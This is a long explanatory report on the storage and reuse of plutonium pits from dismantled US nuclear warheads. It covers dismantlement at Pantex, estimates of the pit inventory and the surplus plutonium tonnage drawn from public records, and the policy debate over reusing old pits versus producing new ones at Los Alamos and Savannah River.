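# Storage and reuse of plutonium pits from dismantled US nuclear warheads

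## What a plutonium pit is and what dismantling a warhead leaves behind

A plutonium pit is a hollow shell of plutonium, sealed in another metal, at the core of a US nuclear warhead's first stage, where the explosion begins. When the United States dismantles a retired warhead, it usually keeps the pit and stores it at the Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas. Pantex also assembles warheads for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that makes and maintains them. *Plutonium Pit Production* (Spaulding, 2025) puts the reserve at 15,000 to 20,000 pits. Spaulding wrote the study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes large-scale production of new pits.

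The United States has not made pits in quantity since 1989 and is now spending heavily to start again, which makes the old pits important. The government could put them into new or refurbished warheads, hold them while it makes new ones, or convert the surplus so that no one can use it in a weapon again. The choice depends partly on technical evidence about how pits age, how they are stored and whether they fit those warheads, and partly on what dismantlement means.

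### The parts of a warhead

Every warhead in the US stockpile has two stages. *Nuclear Weapons* (2014), an audit of dismantlement by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes them in general terms. The first stage, the primary, consists of the pit and a surrounding layer of high explosive. The explosive drives the pit inward until the plutonium sustains a fission chain reaction, in which heavy atomic nuclei split and release energy. Tritium and deuterium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, flow into the pit from a small reservoir and boost the reaction.

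Radiation from the primary then sets off the second stage, called the secondary. Fission and fusion (the joining of light nuclei) in the secondary produce most of the yield. The secondary sits in a sealed unit called the canned subassembly, which can contain highly enriched uranium. The rest of the warhead is non-nuclear and includes arming and firing systems, radars, batteries and, in bombs, parachutes.

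The explosive comes in two kinds, and the difference affects which old pits a new warhead could use. Conventional high explosive, which many older warheads contain, can detonate in a crash or a fire. Insensitive high explosive resists shock, heat and impact far better. In their foreword to Spaulding's study, the physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel point out that the worry is scattered plutonium rather than an accidental nuclear explosion, since US warheads give no nuclear yield unless the explosive detonates symmetrically. An ordinary detonation could scatter plutonium oxide, a powerful carcinogen if people inhale it. Aircraft accidents have scattered plutonium, but accidents with ballistic missile warheads never have. For more than 30 years the Navy resisted switching to insensitive explosive because the extra weight would shorten the range of its missiles.

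A primary must also produce the minimum output that the secondary needs. Its performance margin is the amount by which its expected output exceeds that minimum. With a wide margin, the primary can still work if its pit has aged or a replacement part differs slightly from the original. Cold War designers had reason to keep the margin small, because the military wanted small, light warheads. Garwin and von Hippel repeat a story from Theodore Taylor, a Los Alamos weapon designer, who asked a visiting officer what the designers should aim for and was told "zero weight, infinite yield."

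In 2005 an Energy Department task force criticized existing warhead designs for coming too close to the point of failure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* (2006). The task force also recommended a new family of warheads to replace most or all of the stockpile, according to Medalia's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production Options for Congress* (2014).

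### From deployment to the Pantex cell

For a warhead on a submarine-launched missile, the Defense Department operates the submarine and the missile and sets the military requirements, while the Energy Department designs, makes and maintains the warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). While the warhead is on its missile, it is active and deployed, the category that arms control treaties have limited.

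The Navy may later take a warhead off its missile without retiring it. The warhead can remain active or become inactive. A depot stores inactive warheads with certain components removed and does not renew the short-lived ones unless ordered to reactivate the warhead. GAO explains that some warheads in both groups serve as a hedge in case a fault disables a whole warhead type or international relations worsen.

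The President signs a plan that sets the size and composition of the stockpile for several years ahead, and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy Departments, retires warheads in line with it. A retired warhead is still a complete weapon, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, it counts in the Energy Department's stockpile and no longer in the Defense Department's.

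Retirement does not always lead to dismantlement. The government maintains some retired warheads in "managed retirement" so that it could bring them back if a type in the stockpile failed. Pantex may not take these apart until a committee of the Council approves. A warhead already released for dismantlement can also return to service. Each year the NNSA pulls sample warheads from the stockpile for inspection and tests some of their parts to destruction, and it sometimes uses a retired warhead as a replacement. According to the NNSA, about 2,000 retired warheads were awaiting dismantlement in September 2023.

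When our submarine warhead is due to be dismantled, specialized trucks called Safeguards Transporters carry it to Pantex. Workers inspect it and store it in a magazine in Zone 4, a secure area, until they are ready to take it apart in Zone 12, another secure area. The work there reverses the steps of assembly, according to *Dismantling the Bomb and Managing the Nuclear Materials*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of Congress. In a room called a bay, technicians remove the firing system, other non-nuclear parts, and the nuclear explosive package, which consists of the primary and the canned subassembly.

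If the warhead contains insensitive explosive, workers can finish in the bay. If it contains conventional explosive, they move the package to a cell, which would contain an explosion better. When GAO visited, Pantex had 37 bays and 10 cells for dismantling warheads, but it also needed them for refurbishment and inspection. All nuclear explosive work stops when a thunderstorm is near, because of the risk from electrostatic discharge.

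Each warhead type needs its own tools, procedures, training and safety reviews. OTA reported Energy Department estimates that the main disassembly tasks could take four times as long for one type as for another. Disassembly can damage a pit. In November 1992, a pit's outer layer cracked open while workers were taking apart a W48 warhead. The contamination was minor, but the department halted work on W48s while it investigated.

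### What counts as dismantled

In the last step, technicians separate the high explosive from the pit. Under the NNSA's definition, as GAO reports it, the warhead counts as dismantled once this is done, whatever later happens to the pit, the secondary or any other part. Both nuclear components can still be whole at that point, and the weapons complex begins to account for each part separately instead of accounting for one warhead.

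The NNSA counted even more loosely toward its own dismantlement goal. When it returned a retired warhead to the stockpile to replace one used up in testing, it counted the returned warhead as an equivalent dismantlement. GAO thought this risked misleading people about progress. The NNSA disagreed, arguing that it reinstated such warheads in exchange for others that it did dismantle. NNSA officials said the practice involved perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the annual retired inventory, so it matters more for what the goal meant than for the totals.

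The parts then go separate ways. The routes below combine the accounts of GAO and OTA.

| Part | Destination | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pit | Pantex, Zone 4 | Storage, pending reuse or disposal |
| High explosive | Pantex | Burning in the open air |
| Canned subassembly, with the secondary | Y-12 plant, Tennessee | Storage for possible reuse, or disassembly to recover uranium |
| Tritium | Savannah River Site, South Carolina | Storage and purification for reuse |
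| Other non-nuclear parts | Pantex or the Kansas City Plant, Missouri | Storage for reuse, or destruction and disposal |
| Some classified or contaminated parts | Nevada National Security Site | Burial |

Only the explosive has a single, final destination. Of the roughly 3.35 million non-nuclear components in Pantex's inventory in May 2013, the plant was holding about 3.04 million for possible reuse. The plant's contractors estimated that 1.4 million of the retained parts were ordinary hardware such as screws and bolts. These figures cover only parts still in inventory, so they can't show what share of all parts Pantex had destroyed, but they do show that keeping parts was routine. The NNSA had learned to be cautious about discarding parts. It once buried the center cases of dismantled B61 bombs in Nevada, then dug them up to refurbish other B61s because that cost less than making new ones.

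The future of secondaries is also undecided. The NNSA told GAO that it was retaining many canned subassemblies so that it could choose among them for refurbished warheads, and in case some had aged badly. Others were part of the strategic reserve, the stock of nuclear components and material from dismantled warheads that the government keeps for possible weapon use. The NNSA was holding one type while senior officials considered whether it might help to deflect an asteroid.

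Official descriptions of what will happen to pits have varied. NNSA promised in its *Dismantlement Fact Sheet* (2013) that all weapons retired by 2009 would be "permanently eliminated by 2022" and wrote that pits would be disassembled and eliminated too. But B&W Pantex's *FY14–FY23 Ten-Year Site Plan*, from the same year, lists pit requalification among the plant's missions. Requalification is the inspection and testing that clear a stored pit for reuse in a stockpile warhead.

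A year later GAO described the pits as waiting for either reuse or disposal. OTA had called their storage temporary in 1993, and *About Pantex*, a fact sheet from the plant's operator, Consolidated Nuclear Security, still called it "interim" about three decades later. In its 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) described the dismantlement program as "recovering critical components and materials for NNSA missions," which fits the practice better than calling it elimination.

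### Why the pit limits production

The United States can replace most of what it removes from a warhead. Pantex makes high explosive as well as burning it, and the weapons complex has routinely remade many other components. Since the Cold War, the NNSA has run life extension programs, which refurbish existing warhead types to keep them in service for further decades. These programs have replaced seals, foams, batteries and electronics. They have not so far replaced the plutonium, Spaulding notes, so a refurbished warhead still depends on a Cold War pit.

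Nearly all of those pits came from the Rocky Flats Plant, between Denver and Boulder, Colorado, which began making them in 1952. At its peak the plant made 1,000 to 2,000 a year, and by Spaulding's account it made roughly 70,000 in total. It also had major plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969, and drums of plutonium-machining waste leaked on an outdoor pad. The FBI raided the plant in 1989 over safety and environmental violations, and production stopped before the plant had finished an order of pits for the W88, a submarine missile warhead. The Energy Department considered a restart but announced in January 1992 that the plant's main task would be cleanup, according to GAO's *Nuclear Materials*, published that year.

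The closure also ended the recycling of old pits into new ones. Before then, according to OTA, most components of a dismantled warhead returned to the plants that had made them, and pits went back to Rocky Flats. A press report quoted by Medalia describes a building there as the country's only source of reprocessed plutonium for warheads.

A rough calculation suggests that the arsenal relied heavily on recycled plutonium. If the average pit held about 3 kilograms, the low end of the public estimates that Spaulding cites, 70,000 pits would have needed some 210 metric tons. The Congressional Research Service puts total US production during the Cold War at 103.4 metric tons. The average weight is uncertain, but it would have to be less than half that 3-kilogram estimate for the country to have made so many pits without reusing plutonium.

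After 1989 there was nowhere to send the pits, just as the end of the Cold War brought far more warheads to Pantex. The plant's contractors told GAO that it typically dismantled 1,000 to 2,000 a year in the 1990s, and the NNSA counts 12,088 warheads dismantled from fiscal 1994 through 2023. Not every warhead yielded a plutonium pit, since a few older designs used enriched uranium instead, but most of the reserve came from these dismantlements. The reserve began as a by-product of the factory's closure and became more valuable as a stock of parts when successive attempts to build a replacement factory failed.

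Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which had made the first US pits during the Second World War, took over production on a small scale. Between 2007 and 2011 it made 31 pits for the W88, about a week's output for Rocky Flats at its busiest. The Navy needed them because routine inspection destroys some pits and Rocky Flats had left too few spares. Not all 31 met the full standard for the stockpile, and accounts of the first year differ. Spaulding reports that the laboratory made 11 pits in 2007, eight of which entered the stockpile, but the laboratory told Medalia that it made 17, of which 11 qualified.

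The total is small partly because demand was low. The laboratory said it could have continued making about 10 pits a year, but the Defense Department did not require more. Even at that rate, replacing the pits in a stockpile of about 4,000 warheads would take four centuries. The government now plans to make 80 a year at Los Alamos and a second site in South Carolina, where construction is still at an early stage, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026).

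Dismantling a warhead destroys its explosive, which Pantex can make again, but leaves the pit intact. The United States has struggled to make any new pits since 1989.

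## How many pits Pantex holds and what they are kept for

Pantex holds an estimated 15,000 to 18,500 pits. The government does not publish a current count, so this estimate is based on the number of warheads it reports dismantling and its less frequent reports of the weight of the plutonium it owns. Roughly half of the plutonium in US pits and warheads is surplus, meaning the government has said it will not use it in weapons. The rest remains available for defense, but only part of it is in today's stockpile.

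### Where the published figures come from

The figure of "about 12,000" pits is old. Texas Radiation Online's *Pantex Plutonium Plant*, an unofficial web page, gives 12,067 pits for 1999, double the number a few years earlier. Such an exact count probably came from an official document. The page's estimate that the pits weigh about 60 tons looks far too high, because government accounts put the plutonium at Pantex and in the entire stockpile at 66 to 68 metric tons combined, and the stockpile still contained 10,685 warheads in 1999.

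The figure of "more than 15,000" pits comes from groups that oppose large-scale pit production. *It's Time to Rethink US Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing* (Spaulding, 2025) uses it and adds that more than 5,000 of the stored pits share a single design. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's campaign fact sheet *Expanding Plutonium "Pit" Bomb Core Production*, updated in February 2026, gives the same figure, but a later page refers to up to 15,000 "excess" pits plus 5,000 in a strategic reserve, which would bring the total to as many as 20,000.

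Colman (2025) also used the 20,000 figure in Politico's *Democrats alarmed as Trump eyes weapons material to fuel nuclear reactors*, reporting that the Defense Department relies on that many pits at Pantex for its Minuteman III missiles. That can't be literally true, since there are only 400 silos for those missiles. Regulations allow Pantex to hold 20,000 pits, so someone may have mistaken the limit for the inventory.

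None of these figures is official, but official data can test them.

### Working out the number from dismantlements

The number of pits at Pantex should roughly equal the number of warheads dismantled since Rocky Flats stopped production in 1989, plus any pits received from other sites, minus any that Pantex shipped out or that contained no plutonium.

The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) breaks down by year the 12,088 dismantlements from fiscal 1994 through 2023. This breakdown omits the four fiscal years before that, from October 1989 to September 1993.

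Changes in the size of the stockpile give an estimate of how many warheads Pantex dismantled in the four missing years. The stockpile fell by 18,469 warheads, from 22,217 in September 1989 to 3,748 in September 2023. About 2,000 retired warheads were still intact then, so Pantex must have dismantled about 16,500 since 1989, including about 4,400 in the four missing years. This estimate is close to a minimum because it leaves out warheads that were already awaiting dismantlement in 1989 and any that Pantex assembled afterwards.

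Another estimate uses the contractors' recollection of 1,000 to 2,000 dismantlements a year in the 1990s. At 1,500 a year, the missing years add 6,000 dismantlements.

Another estimate adds the pits from the 6,496 warheads that Pantex dismantled from fiscal 2000 onward to the unofficial count of 12,067 pits in 1999. The 1999 count is plausible because between 10,000 and 11,600 warheads had been dismantled by then, depending on the estimate used for the early years, and a few hundred pits from elsewhere would account for most of the remaining difference.

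| Starting point | Calculation | Total by September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the stockpile since 1989 | 22,217 − 3,748 − 2,000 | About 16,500 |
| Typical working rate in the early 1990s | 12,088 + (4 × 1,500) | About 18,100 |
| Unofficial pit count for 1999 | 12,067 + 6,496 | About 18,600 |

These totals need some adjustment because pits did arrive from other sites. The Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) gives a combined figure for plutonium at Pantex and in the military stockpile, which rose from 66.1 metric tons in 1994 to 67.7 in 2009. Dismantling a warhead doesn't change that figure, since the plutonium only moves from the stockpile to Pantex. The department attributes the increase to the consolidation of pits at Pantex. At about 3 kilograms per pit, the increase of 1.6 metric tons would be some 500 pits, though the 1999 count may already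 include many of them.

The deductions are harder to estimate. A few older warheads had no plutonium pit, routine inspection destroys some pits, and Los Alamos has converted others to plutonium oxide as a step toward disposal. The government does not publish totals for any of these.

About 2,000 is a rough upper limit on the number of pits converted to oxide. In October 2025 the Energy Department offered nuclear companies 19.7 metric tons of surplus plutonium. About 6 metric tons of that was weapon-grade oxide, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025). Those 6 tons would equal about 2,000 pits if all of the oxide had come from pits. The real number is probably much lower, because much of the surplus at the Savannah River Site came from Rocky Flats and Hanford in other forms. But 2,000 is not a strict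 maximum, because some oxide had already gone to waste disposal.

Subtracting 2,000 from the lowest estimate and adding the 500 pits that arrived gives 15,000. "More than 15,000" is therefore a reasonable description even under unfavorable assumptions, and the true number could well be 2,000 or 3,000 higher. It has probably changed little since 2023, when Pantex dismantled only 69 warheads.

The weight of the plutonium can be used to roughly check these estimates. Adding the pits inside stockpile and retired warheads brings the US total to between 22,200 and 24,300. Dividing 67.7 metric tons of plutonium by that total gives 2.8 to 3.0 kilograms per pit, which is at or just under the low end of public estimates of the plutonium in a pit. This does not rule out 20,000 pits at Pantex, which would require an average of about 2.6 kilograms.

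### The limit of 20,000

In April 2018, Reuters' *America's nuclear headache* reported that Pantex had exceeded its 20,000-pit limit. The dismantlement record makes that unlikely. The same three calculations, run only to September 2017, give 15,400 to 17,500 pits. Even if Pantex had dismantled 2,000 warheads a year throughout the early 1990s, the total would have been just under 19,000. Exceeding 20,000 would still have required at least another thousand pits from other sites, about twice what the plutonium accounts suggest, and no deductions.

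The limit could still matter later. If Pantex dismantled all of the roughly 2,000 retired warheads waiting in 2023 and kept every pit, the lowest of the three estimates would rise to 18,500 and the highest to 20,600.

Storage space is a separate constraint. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Weapons Dismantlement and Disposition Program* (2013) counted 60 magazines in the storage area, some full of pits and others set aside for complete warheads and similar assemblies. The office also warned that the warehouses, which held weapon components other than pits, were about 86 percent full.

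### Stockpile support, reserve and surplus

In an audit, the Inspector General described three kinds of nuclear components stored at Pantex: strategic reserve, "national security assets," and surplus with no disposal path. Pantex also keeps components for inspecting and repairing warheads now in the stockpile. The Inspector General did not explain what separates components that support the current stockpile from those in the strategic reserve.

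*Tracking Surplus Plutonium from Weapons to Disposition*, a paper by Allender, Beams and colleagues from the NNSA, the Savannah River laboratory and a contractor, distinguishes "excess" from "surplus" plutonium, terms that most documents use interchangeably. Excess plutonium is plutonium that the government has formally withdrawn from possible weapon use. Surplus plutonium is excess plutonium for which the Energy Department has no other use, such as research.

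The national accounts allow a rough estimate of how many pits are surplus and how many are kept for defense. In 2009 the department listed 23.4 metric tons of surplus weapon-grade plutonium as at Pantex or in warheads due for dismantlement. It listed another 9.0 metric tons, declared surplus in 2007, without giving a location. If those 9.0 metric tons were also all in pits and warheads, the surplus made up 32.4 of the 67.7 metric tons in the combined pool, and 35.3 remained for defense.

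At 2.8 to 3.0 kilograms per pit, this works out as follows:

- **Surplus:** 10,800 to 11,600 pits, some of them still inside retired warheads.
- **Retained for defense:** 11,800 to 12,600 pits, of which 3,748 were in the stockpile in 2023. That leaves 8,000 to 9,000 others, mostly at Pantex.

These numbers do not match Nuclear Watch New Mexico's split of up to 15,000 excess pits and 5,000 in reserve. A surplus of 15,000 pits would have to average less than 2.2 kilograms per pit to fit within 32.4 metric tons. The group's reserve figure may be right if it excludes pits the government keeps as "national security assets" or to support the stockpile. But the government appears to keep well over 5,000 pits beyond those in stockpile warheads. The main weakness of this estimate is that warhead types use different amounts of plutonium, so a split by weight may not match the split by number.

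### Why the surplus totals differ

The National Nuclear Security Administration (2008) gives the official total for plutonium withdrawn from weapon use as 61.5 metric tons. According to Allender and colleagues, in 1994 and 1995 the government declared as excess 38.2 metric tons of weapon-grade plutonium, which contains less than 7 percent plutonium-240, and 14.3 metric tons of other plutonium. It added 9.0 metric tons in 2007. This left 38.0 metric tons for national defense, out of the 99.5 that the government owned in 1994.

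The higher figure of 66 metric tons appears in *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank, of the plan to use surplus plutonium as reactor fuel. CSIS puts the 2012 stockpile at 99.5 metric tons, with 66 designated as surplus. Both numbers match 1994 entries in the accounts that the department published in 2012. In those accounts, 66.1 metric tons is the combined holding of Pantex and the military, including the plutonium in every deployed warhead. CSIS seems to have mistaken this for the surplus.

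Other totals differ because they count different things. In 2019, GAO put the surplus still awaiting disposal at 57.2 metric tons. That is close to the 57.1 tons left after subtracting the 4.4 tons disposed of as waste by the end of 2011 from the 61.5 tons.

| Metric tons | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | CSIS | Probably all plutonium at Pantex and in the stockpile in 1994, surplus or not |
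| 61.5 | National Nuclear Security Administration | Everything withdrawn from weapon use since 1994 |
| 57.2 | GAO | The same, minus material already discarded as waste |
| 54 | Reuters | Probably the 61.5 without the plutonium in spent reactor fuel |
| 43.4 | Department of Energy | Weapon-grade surplus remaining in 2009 |

None of these totals can be converted directly into a number of pits. The NNSA described the 61.5 metric tons as "roughly 7,600 nuclear weapons-worth," which assumes about 8 kilograms per weapon, nearly three times the average pit weight estimated above. Much of the material never came from pits. For example, the 3.5 metric tons of Rocky Flats plutonium that the department had sent to waste by 2009 consisted of leftovers from processing.

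By 2009, the Department of Energy's records showed 2.4 metric tons more plutonium than it could find in its inventory. The department traced most of the difference to Hanford and Rocky Flats, and thought that early records had understated how much plutonium went into waste. There is no sign that pits are missing from Pantex.

### Who assigns a pit, and who can change its status

Presidents and energy secretaries have set the overall amounts. President Clinton announced the first large withdrawal in March 1995. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman announced the additional 9 metric tons at the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual conference in 2007.

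In 1997 the government had 46.8 metric tons of plutonium allocated to national security. GAO could not be certain this was the correct amount because the categories in the original division lacked a technical basis, according to *Department of Energy*, its audit of plutonium needs and costs that year. Ten years later Bodman's announcement cut the allocation by almost a fifth, although the stockpile had shrunk by nearly half in the meantime.

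The Energy Department's Office of Nuclear Materials Integration compiles a classified annual document, the Pit Master Report, that records the status of individual pits. According to Allender and colleagues, it lists deployed and dismantled components by weapon system and quantity, and shows whether the department manages them as excess or for national security. Each year an NNSA office checks the department's holdings against the declarations. The United States also reports its total excess plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

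Outsiders know the declared tonnage but not how many pits of each type are in each category. The public accounts also combine the plutonium at Pantex with the plutonium in the military stockpile, so they don't show the weight of the stored pits alone. The Department of Energy has relaxed this kind of secrecy before. Its *Declassified Stockpile Data 1945 to 1994* omitted the size of the stockpile after 1961, but the department has since published those figures.

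The surplus declarations were meant to last, and the department said the first 38.2 metric tons "would never be used to build nuclear weapons." But the declarations specify a quantity of plutonium rather than particular pits, so the department can exchange one pit for another, and it may have done so. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a campaign group, reported in the early 2000s that the department had reclassified some surplus pits as "national assets" while maintaining that the total in surplus pits was still 21.3 metric tons. The equivalent official figure for 2009 was 23.4 metric tons, so any such changes had not reduced the overall surplus by then.

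While a surplus pit is intact, it is mainly policy that keeps it from being reused in a weapon. Converting the pit to oxide or waste makes the decision not to reuse it much harder to reverse.

### Pressure on the reserve since 2025

The most recent attempt to change how many pits are kept for defense would reduce the number. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to offer surplus plutonium to industry as reactor fuel. A July 31 memo by Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly, which Colman saw, proposed supplying 25 metric tons, with 18.5 tons coming from existing surplus and 6.5 from "material in classified form," which an official identified as pits. The 6.5 tons would amount to about 2,200 or 2,300 pits.

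An internal email from the same month described Danly as displeased with how much plutonium the department wanted to keep for weapons. In September, three Democratic members of Congress argued that the government should not take apart pits that might reduce the need for new ones. The department declined to confirm or deny its plans to Politico.

The formal offer in October was smaller and excluded most pits. It covered 19.7 metric tons of plutonium, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials found that only about 1 metric ton of this was weapon-grade, the kind used in pits. That is enough for perhaps 350 pits. The Department of Energy (2026) began negotiations with five companies on May 27, 2026, and said in June that the talks were continuing.

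Only 7.1 metric tons, a little over a third of the total, is weapon-grade by the Panel's breakdown. Some critics, including Clarke in *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (2026) and the South Carolina Environmental Law Project in *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026), have described the whole amount as weapon-grade.

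## Three views of what should happen to the stored pits

The government plans to keep thousands of old pits in reserve and make new ones. Critics of the plan want the government to use the pits it has before making more. Advocates of lasting arms reductions are mainly concerned with the surplus pits, which they want the government to convert so that they cannot be used in weapons again. These positions overlap, because the government could convert the surplus whether it makes new pits or reuses old ones.

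### Keep the old pits and make new ones

In *Testimony Statement of Teresa Robbins*, Robbins (2025) told Congress as the NNSA's acting head that the stockpile "remains safe, secure, reliable, and effective." The agency argues, however, that the country will need a factory in later decades and has to start on it early to have it in time.

Part of the case rests on uncertainty about aging. Plutonium's radioactive decay gradually changes the metal. In a 2023 fact sheet, the NNSA wrote that it is difficult to predict how much a pit's properties will change, and harder still to predict how those changes will affect a warhead. No pit has yet reached the ages that matter. The available experiments are also subcritical, meaning they stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, so scientists must extrapolate from them to a real nuclear explosion.

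The NNSA supports more research but does not want to wait for the results. Its *Pit Production Contingency Plans* (2021), a report to Congress, called any delay "an extremely high-risk approach." The agency estimated that if the government stopped work long enough for the project teams to break up, it could take 15 years after a restart to produce the first usable pit. A serious aging problem discovered during that time could not be fixed quickly.

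At 80 pits a year, replacing the pits in all 3,748 warheads of the 2023 stockpile would take about 47 years. If full production began in 2035, the work would finish around 2082, when the youngest Rocky Flats pits would be 93 years old. At 30 a year it would take 125 years, which is why the NNSA considers Los Alamos alone too small for the current stockpile. So the agency only has to show that nobody can rule out problems before pits reach about 90, not that pits fail at 60 or 70.

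By the same arithmetic, a factory that makes more pits a year could start later, an option the NNSA tends to leave out of its argument. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, estimated in 2006 that most types of primary would last at least 100 years. If that is right, a factory making 80 pits a year could start in about 2042 and still replace every pit in time. A factory making 205 a year, a rate the NNSA has studied, could start decades later. The case for starting now is strongest if the factory is small and the country wants to replace every pit.

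Supporters of modernization add that a production line is hard to bring back once it is gone. In *Responsive Infrastructure*, a National Institute for Public Policy paper, Scheber (2025) describes how the Energy Department moved welding machines from Rocky Flats to Los Alamos in the 1990s. Some of the same operators used them for the same tasks, but the welds were unacceptable. Engineers eventually traced the fault to the lower air pressure in the New Mexico mountains. Scheber also worries that life extension programs exercise only some of the skills needed to design and build a warhead, and that the engineers who once used the other skills have mostly not needed them for decades.

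Missed target dates support Scheber's point about difficulty. Scheber writes that in 2015 the NNSA planned to be able to make 50 to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos by 2023. The target date for 80 a year then moved to 2030 and later to about 2035. Scheber concludes that the country should hurry, though a skeptic could equally conclude that it shouldn't rely on the factory for anything urgent.

The remaining argument is that military requirements have changed. New missiles and aircraft can subject a warhead to different conditions, and the NNSA says the available old pits might not suit them. The Defense Department also wants newer safety and security features, including insensitive high explosive in some warheads that now use the conventional kind. Robbins told Congress that the United States may have to deter Russia and China at the same time, a problem it did not have in the Cold War. Scheber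 thinks 80 pits a year will probably be too few and recommends planning for more than the present stockpile needs.

The NNSA sees the stored pits mostly as a backup. Its 2021 report lists reuse as one of three fallbacks if the factories for new pits are late, along with running extra shifts once production starts and delivering warheads more slowly. The agency could put old pits into every warhead of a given type, or put new pits into the deployed warheads and old ones into the hedge, the warheads kept in reserve. It disliked both options because old pits might not meet every requirement and would be 80 to 100 years old when the warheads retired.

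The NNSA objects to making reuse the general policy, although some of its current programs depend on it. "As long as nuclear weapons exist, we will need a pit production capability," Robbins said. Until the pit factories work, the agency has a good reason to keep old pits, even if it would rather not use them.

### Where new production stands

Federal law requires the NNSA to be able to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030 (section 2538a of title 50 of the US Code). The agency gave up on that date years ago. In 2019 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which the NNSA had commissioned to compare ways of making pits, found that none could meet the 2030 date and that none was clearly better than the plan the government had announced in 2018, for 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site.

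According to The Washington Times (2025), the law also sets earlier requirements of at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in fiscal 2025 and 30 in fiscal 2026, which ended this September. An NNSA spokesman declined to say whether Los Alamos had met the requirement, citing classification. Greg Mello, director of the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organization, told the paper that the laboratory had made one qualifying pit between October 2023 and October 2025.

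That pit was for the W87-1, a new warhead for the Sentinel, the land-based missile that will replace the Minuteman III. On October 1, 2024, inspectors marked it with a diamond stamp, which means a component is fit for the stockpile. According to the NNSA (2024), the laboratories and plants had spent eight years developing the processes needed to make and accept it. Los Alamos had built more than 40 practice pits by 2023, so its staff can do more than the single stamped pit suggests, but it is still far from making pits at a production rate.

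Officials have since set higher targets without withdrawing the old ones. Robbins said in May 2025 that Los Alamos would be able to make 30 pits a year by 2028, and that confidence in that rate would grow as workers installed equipment into the early 2030s. In February 2026 David Beck, the NNSA official in charge of weapons programs, asked for twice as many, according to *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang 2026). Two months later the agency released a draft environmental study of a much larger program at both sites, according to *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang 2026).

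| Plan | Los Alamos, pits a year | Savannah River, pits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Policy since 2018 | 30 | 50 |
| Beck's memo, February 2026 | 60 by the end of 2028, with the ability to reach 100 | No target reported |
| Draft environmental study, April 2026 | Up to 80 | Up to 125 |

The policy is still 80 pits a year in total. The figure of 205 shows an interest in expansion but not a decision, because an environmental study sets the limits of what an agency may later choose to do. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has separately promised a total of more than 100 pits during the Trump administration, which ends in January 2029. Meeting that promise would have required an average of about 30 pits a year from October 2025.

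Equipment is the main obstacle at Los Alamos. The laboratory has to remove old machinery and install new in a working plutonium building, often at night in rooms where staff make pits by day. GAO blamed recent delays partly on the effort to finish the first W87-1 pit and partly on the difficulty of buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium.

At Savannah River, the NNSA is converting an unfinished plant originally meant to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. In 2018 the agency estimated that the conversion would cost $1.8 billion to $4.6 billion. Its fiscal 2027 budget request used $25 billion as a placeholder. In October 2026 it set a formal baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is about five times the upper end of the 2018 estimate for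 the whole conversion.

The NNSA expects to complete the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035, while GAO reported a completion date of September 2035. Liang notes that some NNSA employees told GAO they doubted the schedule, and that GAO rated the contractor's work unsatisfactory. Once built, the plant will need more time to reach 50 pits a year. According to the NNSA's fact sheet, plants of this kind have historically needed several years of testing and approvals, and then more time to increase output. A combined rate of 80 pits a year by 2035 therefore looks optimistic.

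Nobody has published a full cost for the program. In a December 2025 letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), critics in Congress cite GAO's count of $33 billion to $43 billion in current and planned budget requests and say that even this is probably incomplete. For fiscal 2027 the NNSA asked for $4.9 billion for plutonium work, compared with $3.4 billion the year before. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on the agency's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, and combined delays from 9 years to 30.

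On August 11, 2025, Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly ordered the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments to complete a special study of the program within 120 days. Los Alamos Study Group's *Energy Department asks its Office of Enterprise Assessments for special study* (2025) quotes the order, which covers lines of authority, risk management, contractors' accountability and how leaders resolve problems. Congress later told the NNSA to hand over a copy of the study. Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued for it in the summer of 2026 (Horwath, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*, 2026).

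Critics have hoped that this study would change the program's direction. Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists called it "a chance for a much-needed change of course" in Axios' *Energy Department orders "special" investigation of plutonium pit problems* (2025). The order gives limited grounds for that hope, because Danly asked how to manage pit production better, not whether the country needs it. He also wrote that delay could bring "significant cost increases and risks to national security."

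### Use the existing pits before making more

The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts that old pits will not last forever, but mainly argues that aging has little to do with the current program to make new ones. Spaulding argues that new warheads are creating the demand for new pits even though thousands of surplus pits are in storage. If the government canceled or changed those warheads, most of the urgency to make new pits would disappear.

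The NNSA's testimony supports the factual part of this. Robbins told Congress that the W87-1 and the W93, a planned warhead for submarine-launched missiles, "are setting the pace and quantity for pit production now." The disagreement is over whether the country needs those warheads and whether the warheads require new pits.

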